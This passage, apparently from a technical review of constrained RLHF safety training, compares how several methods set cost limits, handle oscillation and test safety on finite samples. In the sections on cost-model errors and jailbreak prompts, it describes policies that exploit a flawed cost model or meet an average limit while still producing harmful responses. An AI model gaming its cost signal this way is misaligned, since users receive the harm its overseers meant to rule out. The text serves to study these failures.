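| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH | 62.3%, 578 tokens | 73.0%, 395 tokens | 73.9%, 288 tokens |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, GSM8K | 94.7%, 456 tokens | 97.1%, 498 tokens | 97.7%, 101 tokens |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, MATH | 70.3%, 1,007 tokens | 82.9%, 557 tokens | 82.8%, 271 tokens |

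Compared with training on correctness alone, AALC shortened responses by 27 to 80 per cent and changed accuracy by less than one point. The problems were fairly easy, and training allowed only about 1,000 tokens per response, so the results are weak evidence about tasks that need long reasoning. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 30.0 per cent with AALC and 32.3 per cent with correctness alone. The shorter responses also left out explanation that a reader might want.

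In AALC, the designer still has to set a threshold by choosing β. With β at 8, the length reward started to act at about 45 per cent of the target instead of 95 per cent, and accuracy on MATH fell from 73 to 71 per cent. But a high β makes the reward sensitive to noise. The validation set had about 375 questions, so four more wrong answers lower accuracy by about a point, and a drop from 70 to 69 per cent cuts a^β from 1 to 0.16.

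### A procedure for setting thresholds

1. State each limit in something people can count, such as errors per hundred responses or tokens. For a learned score, use the predicted rate of preference over a reference response.
2. Measure the starting model, then train briefly on the constrained reward alone to see what the policy can reach. Set the limit between the two levels.
3. If the reward is a learned score, have people rate responses during that run, and set the limit no higher than the level at which their ratings peak. Check the peak again with all the rewards in use.
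4. Train with all the constraints and read the settled multipliers. Tighten a limit whose multiplier is zero if a lower rate would be useful. Loosen one whose multiplier is at its ceiling if the violation rate has stopped improving.
5. For the remaining limits, convert the multiplier into a price and compare it with what the improvement is worth. Change the limit in small steps.
6. Keep collecting ratings after the policy meets its limits, because quality can change while a learned score stays at its threshold.

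## How constraints come to be violated

Even a well-chosen limit may fail to prevent the responses it was meant to rule out. It may apply only to an average, so individual responses can still exceed it. The policy's cost may still be oscillating above and below the limit when training stops. The measured cost may be wrong, or users may send prompts unlike those used in training.

### Harmful responses behind a safe average

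Suppose a policy writes 100 responses, 90 with a cost of −1 and 10 with a cost of +8, where a positive cost means harm. The average cost is −0.1, so the policy meets a limit of zero although a tenth of its responses are harmful. If each safe response instead had a cost of −2, the policy could write 20 harmful responses out of 100 and still meet the limit.

A rectified cost removes this credit by counting only the excess over the limit, max(c − d, 0), for each response. The 90 safe responses then count as zero, and the average rectified cost is 0.8. The policy can lower this average only by causing harm less often or less severely. LACONIC rectifies the length cost in its policy update, though its multiplier still depends on the plain average. Requiring the average rectified cost to be zero would forbid every violation. A language model gives almost every response some probability, so it cannot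 meet this limit and the designer has to allow a small positive amount.

CS-RLHF, the method in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, also rectifies the cost, but only after averaging. Its policy maximises

$$J_R-\lambda\max\left(J_C-d,\,0\right),$$

where λ is fixed. In the example, the average cost is already below zero, so there is no penalty and training has no reason to remove the ten harmful responses. The paper acknowledges that it enforces safety on average, and argues that a limit on every response would make optimisation brittle.

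CS-RLHF's cost is an estimated probability of harm between 0 and 1, so a limit on its average works much like a limit on the violation rate. The paper lists training thresholds of −0.4 and −0.5. If these are meant literally, no policy could meet them, because the cost cannot be negative, and the penalty would never switch off. If the minus sign is only notation, a threshold of 0.5 would let about half of the responses be harmful.

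The method applies the per-response version only after training, when it picks from ten finished responses the one with the highest reward minus λ times that response's rectified cost. On 80 prompts, a human reviewer found 76 of the chosen responses safe and 73 both safe and helpful. When the same procedure was used with a model trained by Safe RLHF, 49 were safe and 44 were both safe and helpful.

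### Limiting the whole distribution of costs

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, replace the limit on the average with a comparison of two distributions. Their method, RAD, sorts the costs of the policy's responses from lowest to highest and does the same for the reference model. If the policy's cost is no higher at any position in the list, its distribution is at least as safe in a sense called first-order stochastic dominance. With Q(q) for the cost at position q, where q runs from 0 to 1, the improvement is

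$$D=\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\left(Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(q)-Q_\pi(q),\,0\right)dq,$$

and a multiplier enforces a minimum value of D, which was 10 in the experiments. The weights w(q) set how much each part of the distribution matters. They can be equal, rise towards the highest costs, or cover only the worst responses. Adding a constant to every cost leaves D unchanged, which suits a cost model trained only on comparisons, as RAD's is.

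With equal weights, a policy can meet the constraint even if its most harmful responses get worse. Suppose 90 of the reference model's 100 responses have a cost of 0 and 10 have a cost of +5, while 90 of the trained policy's have a cost of −12 and 10 have a cost of +8. The formula ignores positions where the policy is worse than the reference, so the improvement is 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, which meets the minimum of 10. If all the weight falls on the worst tenth, the improvement is zero and the policy fails. RAD's guarantee includes a correction for the ignored positions, and Chittepu and colleagues expect this correction to shrink towards zero as training converges.

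RAD was tested on Qwen2.5-3B with seven sets of weights, with three training runs for each, and compared with Safe RLHF. The cost model rated 93 per cent of Safe RLHF's responses safe. RAD scored 97 per cent with weight only on the worst responses, and 94 to 96 per cent with weights that rose towards them. It scored 92 per cent with equal weights and 88 per cent when it used only a single position in the distribution. The gain therefore came from emphasising the worst responses, since comparing whole distributions with equal weights did no better than limiting the average cost, as Safe RLHF does.

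The version that counted only the worst responses had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF but a lower cost in the tail. It was less helpful, according to the reward model. Four of the seven versions, including the one with equal weights, were about as helpful as Safe RLHF. These scores come from the same reward and cost models that guided the training, so harm that the cost model misses would not show up in them.

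### Oscillation and the last policy

A policy and its learned multiplier can oscillate during training. The multiplier rises until the policy becomes overcautious, then falls until violations return. If the violation rate swings between 4 and 16 per cent, its average of 10 per cent meets a 10 per cent limit, but a developer who stops training at the peak deploys a model with a 16 per cent violation rate.

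Many convergence guarantees, including the theorem of Du and colleagues, cover only a mixture that chooses at random among all the policies visited in training. Deploying that mixture would mean saving every policy, which is impractical for large models. Averaging the networks' parameters gives a different policy, which the theorem does not cover.

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* illustrates the problem with a simple game. One player changes x to raise the product xy, and the other changes y to lower it. The solution is x = y = 0. If both players take steps of size α at the same time, the updates are

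$$x\leftarrow x+\alpha y,\qquad y\leftarrow y-\alpha x,$$

and each step multiplies the distance from the solution by √(1 + α²). With α at 0.1 and a start at (1, 0), the pair circles the solution about once every 63 steps. After 100 steps it is 1.64 times as far away as at the start, though the average over each circle stays much closer to zero. A KL penalty damps the policy's side of this motion. The Lagrangian is still linear in the multiplier, however, so the standard method has no general guarantee for the last policy.

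The paper's remedy, the optimistic primal-dual method, bases each update on a prediction. In every round it takes a trial step for both the policy and the multiplier, then returns to the starting point and updates each using the predicted value of the other.

The language-model experiment simplifies this by applying the prediction only to the multiplier. If g_t is the amount by which the policy exceeds the limit at step t, the multiplier's update uses 2g_t − g_{t−1} instead of g_t. When the excess falls from 0.10 to 0.04, this gives 0.08 − 0.10 = −0.02, so the multiplier starts to fall before the policy meets the limit, which reduces the risk of overshooting.

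For the full method, the paper proves that the last policy and multiplier approach the solution at a geometric rate. The bound on their combined error is proportional to ρᵗ for some ρ below 1, so if ρ were 0.9, the bound would halve about every seven rounds. The theorem makes four assumptions:

- Some policy meets every constraint with room to spare.
- The rewards are bounded.
- The reference model gives every possible response at least some minimum probability.
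- Each update finds the exact optimum among all possible policies.

A neural network cannot satisfy the last of these. For networks, the paper proves convergence only to a region around the solution. The size of that region depends on the errors in each update and on the minimum probability, which is tiny for long text. If every token in a 100-token response has a probability of one half, the whole response has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. The theorem therefore gives little idea of how close a real run will get to the solution.

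In an example with two possible responses, the standard method kept oscillating while the optimistic method settled at the solution. The larger experiment fine-tuned a reproduction of Alpaca-7B with the released Safe RLHF reward and cost models. The optimistic method met the safety constraint and scored better than the standard method on both reward and safety. The experiment used large step sizes to make the standard method unstable, so it shows that the optimistic method can stabilise an unstable run but doesn't show whether it improves a run with well-chosen step sizes.

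### Whether a fixed penalty can replace the multiplier

CS-RLHF fixes the multiplier so that it cannot oscillate. The paper claims that a large enough penalty guarantees that the policy stays within the limit. An established argument about exact penalties supports part of this claim.

Let λ* be the value at which a learned multiplier would settle, and V the highest objective that any policy can reach within the limit. The inequality behind the multiplier's use as a price gives J_R − λ*(J_C − d) ≤ V for every policy. If the fixed penalty λ is greater than λ*, any policy that breaks the limit satisfies

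$$J_R-\lambda\,(J_C-d)<J_R-\lambda^*(J_C-d)\le V.$$

The best policy within the limit scores V and incurs no penalty. Every policy that breaks the limit scores lower than V if the fixed penalty is larger than the value at which a learned multiplier would settle. If that value is 0.8, fixed penalties of 1 and 20 have the same ideal solution.

An ordinary weighted sum keeps rewarding lower costs even after the policy has met the limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* demonstrates this by choosing among finished responses according to reward minus λ times cost. When λ was above its calibrated value, the chosen responses met the limit but were less helpful than the limit required.

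The exact-penalty argument depends on a finite λ* for which the inequality holds. Such a λ* exists if the policy can be any probability distribution, the objective includes a KL penalty, and some policy stays strictly within the limit. But a neural network can represent only some distributions, and training may not find the best of them. The designer also has to know that λ exceeds λ*, which is hard to establish without solving the original problem.

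The theorem in CS-RLHF does not depend on λ*, but its guarantee is weaker. According to the theorem, if rewards lie between −R_max and R_max and λ ≥ R_max/ε, the average cost exceeds the limit by at most ε. The proof assumes that the best policy within the limit has a non-negative average reward. Without that assumption, the required penalty doubles. With R_max = 10 and the penalty of 20 used in training, the theorem allows an excess of 0.5, which is half the range of the cost. Lowering this bound to 0.01 would require a penalty of 1,000.

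A large penalty would make learning difficult in CS-RLHF, which switches the whole penalty on or off according to the average cost of each batch. With a limit of 0.5, the weight on cost jumps from 0 to 20 when the batch average moves from 0.49 to 0.51. A batch can exceed the limit by chance even when the policy complies overall. If 5 per cent of responses are harmful, the limit is 10 per cent and each batch has 16 responses, about 19 per cent of batches will contain at least two harmful responses and trigger the full penalty. The resulting large, unnecessary pushes towards safety can cancel many small gains in helpfulness.

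The size of the penalty mattered in the paper's experiments. With λ at 30, every response plotted was within the safe region, but helpfulness fell substantially. When λ varied between 3 and 10, many responses to jailbreak prompts, which disguise harmful requests to get past a model's safeguards, remained unsafe. The team chose 20 after trying several values and acknowledges that the right value depends on the task. A fixed penalty therefore removes the need to adjust a multiplier during training, but finding a suitable value takes several training runs.

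It may still be a good trade. The team trained four models to separate the effect of the penalty from that of their new cost model, and human reviewers judged the responses to 200 jailbreak prompts from a public benchmark, JailbreakBench:

| Cost model | Penalty | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Learned multiplier | 57.0% | 47.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed | 67.5% | 62.5% |
| CS-RLHF | Learned multiplier | 71.0% | 64.5% |
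| CS-RLHF | Fixed | 91.5% | 85.5% |

The fixed penalty improved both measures with either cost model, so a value of 20 did not make the model refuse everything. However, the fixed penalty was tuned by a search, and the comparison does not show how much a similar search over the learned multiplier's step size would have helped.

### Testing the cost on a finite sample

Training estimates the average cost from a limited number of responses, so a policy can appear to meet a limit by luck. The risk grows when a developer compares many versions of a policy on the same prompts and keeps the best. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with HC-RLHF, a method that sets some prompts aside for a final test.

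During training, the method uses a deliberately pessimistic constraint. The policy must satisfy m̂ + Kŝ ≤ τ, where m̂ and ŝ are the estimated average and standard deviation of the costs and τ is the limit. K is larger when the batches or the test set are small. The paper uses batches of 64 responses, a test set of 4,000 and a 10 per cent tolerance for error, which give a K of about 0.69. If the costs have a standard deviation of 2.7, the average has to be at least about 1.9 below the limit.

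The trained policy then answers the prompts that were set aside. The test calculates an upper bound on the true average cost,

$$U=\bar c+\frac{s}{\sqrt m}\,t_{1-\delta,\,m-1},$$

where c̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the m measured costs, δ is the tolerated chance of error, and t comes from Student's t-distribution. If U is within the limit, the method returns the policy. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution, and the developer can go back to an earlier model.

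For the 100 responses in the first example, the average is −0.1 and the standard deviation is about 2.7. With δ at 0.1, the upper bound on the average is +0.25, so the policy fails a limit of zero. With 4,000 responses in the same proportions, the average is more certain, so the bound falls to −0.05 and the policy passes, although a tenth of the responses are still harmful.

The procedure guarantees that the probability of returning a policy with an average cost above the limit is at most δ. If δ is 0.1, this does not mean that 90 per cent of responses are safe, or that a policy that passes the test has a 90 per cent chance of being safe. If training produced only unsafe policies, the test might still pass one in ten of them, and every policy it passed would be unsafe. The calculation also assumes that the sample average is normally distributed, which is a reasonable approximation for large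 samples.

The researchers ran the whole procedure 30 times with a small model, 1,000 prompts and δ set to 0.1. No returned policy exceeded the limit on a large separate dataset. This fits the guarantee, though 30 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 9.5 per cent. Every policy passed the test, so the experiment does not show whether the test would reject an unsafe one.

The pessimistic training constraint has more direct support. In single runs with limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12, HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. Greater caution did not make the model less helpful in a comparison on 100 prompts. GPT-4 preferred HC-RLHF's responses for helpfulness on 55 prompts and Safe RLHF's on 30. For harmlessness, it preferred HC-RLHF's on 46 and Safe RLHF's on 29.

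### Errors in the cost model

HC-RLHF's guarantee applies to the average score from the learned cost model. If the model gives a harmful response a cost of −1, the test counts that response as safe. A larger sample makes the estimate of the average score more precise but doesn't correct this error. Chittepu and colleagues also train the cost model on comparisons alone, so a limit of zero does not mark a boundary that people have judged to be safe.

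A cost model can mark harmful responses as safe. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, the cost model marked 898 of 1,000 responses from the paper's own policy as safe, but an expert found 56 of those unsafe. Enforcing a limit through this model would leave those 56 violations undetected. Training can make such errors more common, because a harmful response that the cost model marks as safe can earn a high reward without a penalty.

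The same paper argues that Safe RLHF's way of training a cost model causes errors in the other direction, which make a policy too cautious. Five responses to a prompt give ten comparisons but only five safety labels. In the paper's example, the safest response has a cost of −0.9, and repeated comparisons push another safe response's cost up to about +0.1, which counts as unsafe. But the example holds the safest response's cost fixed. If training could also lower that cost, both responses could stay below zero in the right order, so the error is not inevitable.

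The paper also tested both kinds of cost model on 1,000 labelled responses from the Safe RLHF data. Safe RLHF's model caught all 534 unsafe responses but also marked 422 of the 466 safe ones as unsafe. A classifier trained on labels from the same data wrongly marked 22 safe responses as unsafe and missed 8 unsafe ones. The accuracy of Safe RLHF's model in this test was 58 per cent, far below the 85 per cent or more that Safe RLHF reported for its own cost models. The difference may come from the model version or how the scores were converted, so the size of the classifier's improvement over Safe RLHF's model is uncertain.

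### Prompts that change after training

Whether a policy meets a constraint on an average depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose a policy writes harmful responses to 1 per cent of ordinary prompts and 40 per cent of jailbreak prompts. If jailbreaks make up 2 per cent of the training prompts, the overall rate is 1.78 per cent, which meets a 2 per cent limit. If they make up 10 per cent of prompts after deployment, the same policy's rate is 4.9 per cent, which exceeds the limit. A guarantee for the training mix does not cover the new one, and HC-RLHF's theorem explicitly assumes that the mix stays the same.

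This matters for safety, because Safe RLHF's policy gave unsafe responses to more than two-fifths of the JailbreakBench prompts. CS-RLHF did much better, but its dataset includes 200 prompts modelled on the benchmark's design, so the test was more familiar to its cost model.

Chittepu and colleagues also tested RAD on HarmBench, another set of prompts designed to draw out harmful responses, which they had not used to train or select any model. In pairwise comparisons, GPT-4o-mini judged Safe RLHF's response less harmful than the starting model's on 68 per cent of prompts and more harmful on 12 per cent, so even limiting average harm helped somewhat on new prompts. RAD with exponentially rising weights beat Safe RLHF on 28 per cent of prompts, lost on 20 per cent and tied on the rest. With equal weights, it won on 38 per cent and lost on 40 per cent. Emphasising the tail may therefore help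 on unfamiliar prompts, but results varied considerably between runs. Pairwise comparisons also cannot show whether any model stayed within its limit.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* suggests adding a margin in case prompts differ from those used for calibration. The developer resamples the calibration prompts many times, calculates a multiplier for each sample and uses one of the higher values. The paper offers this as a practical precaution without a theoretical guarantee. Because resampling only changes the proportions of prompts already in the calibration set, it cannot show how the model will respond to kinds of prompts that the set lacks.

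None of these tests involves a format constraint. Models are known to exceed length limits on harder problems, as LACONIC's overshoot on test prompts shows, and they could break format limits in the same way if new prompts call for longer or more complex responses. Format errors are easier to monitor, though, because a program can count them on real prompts without a learned cost model. The developer still has to act on the count, because the multiplier stops adjusting when training ends.
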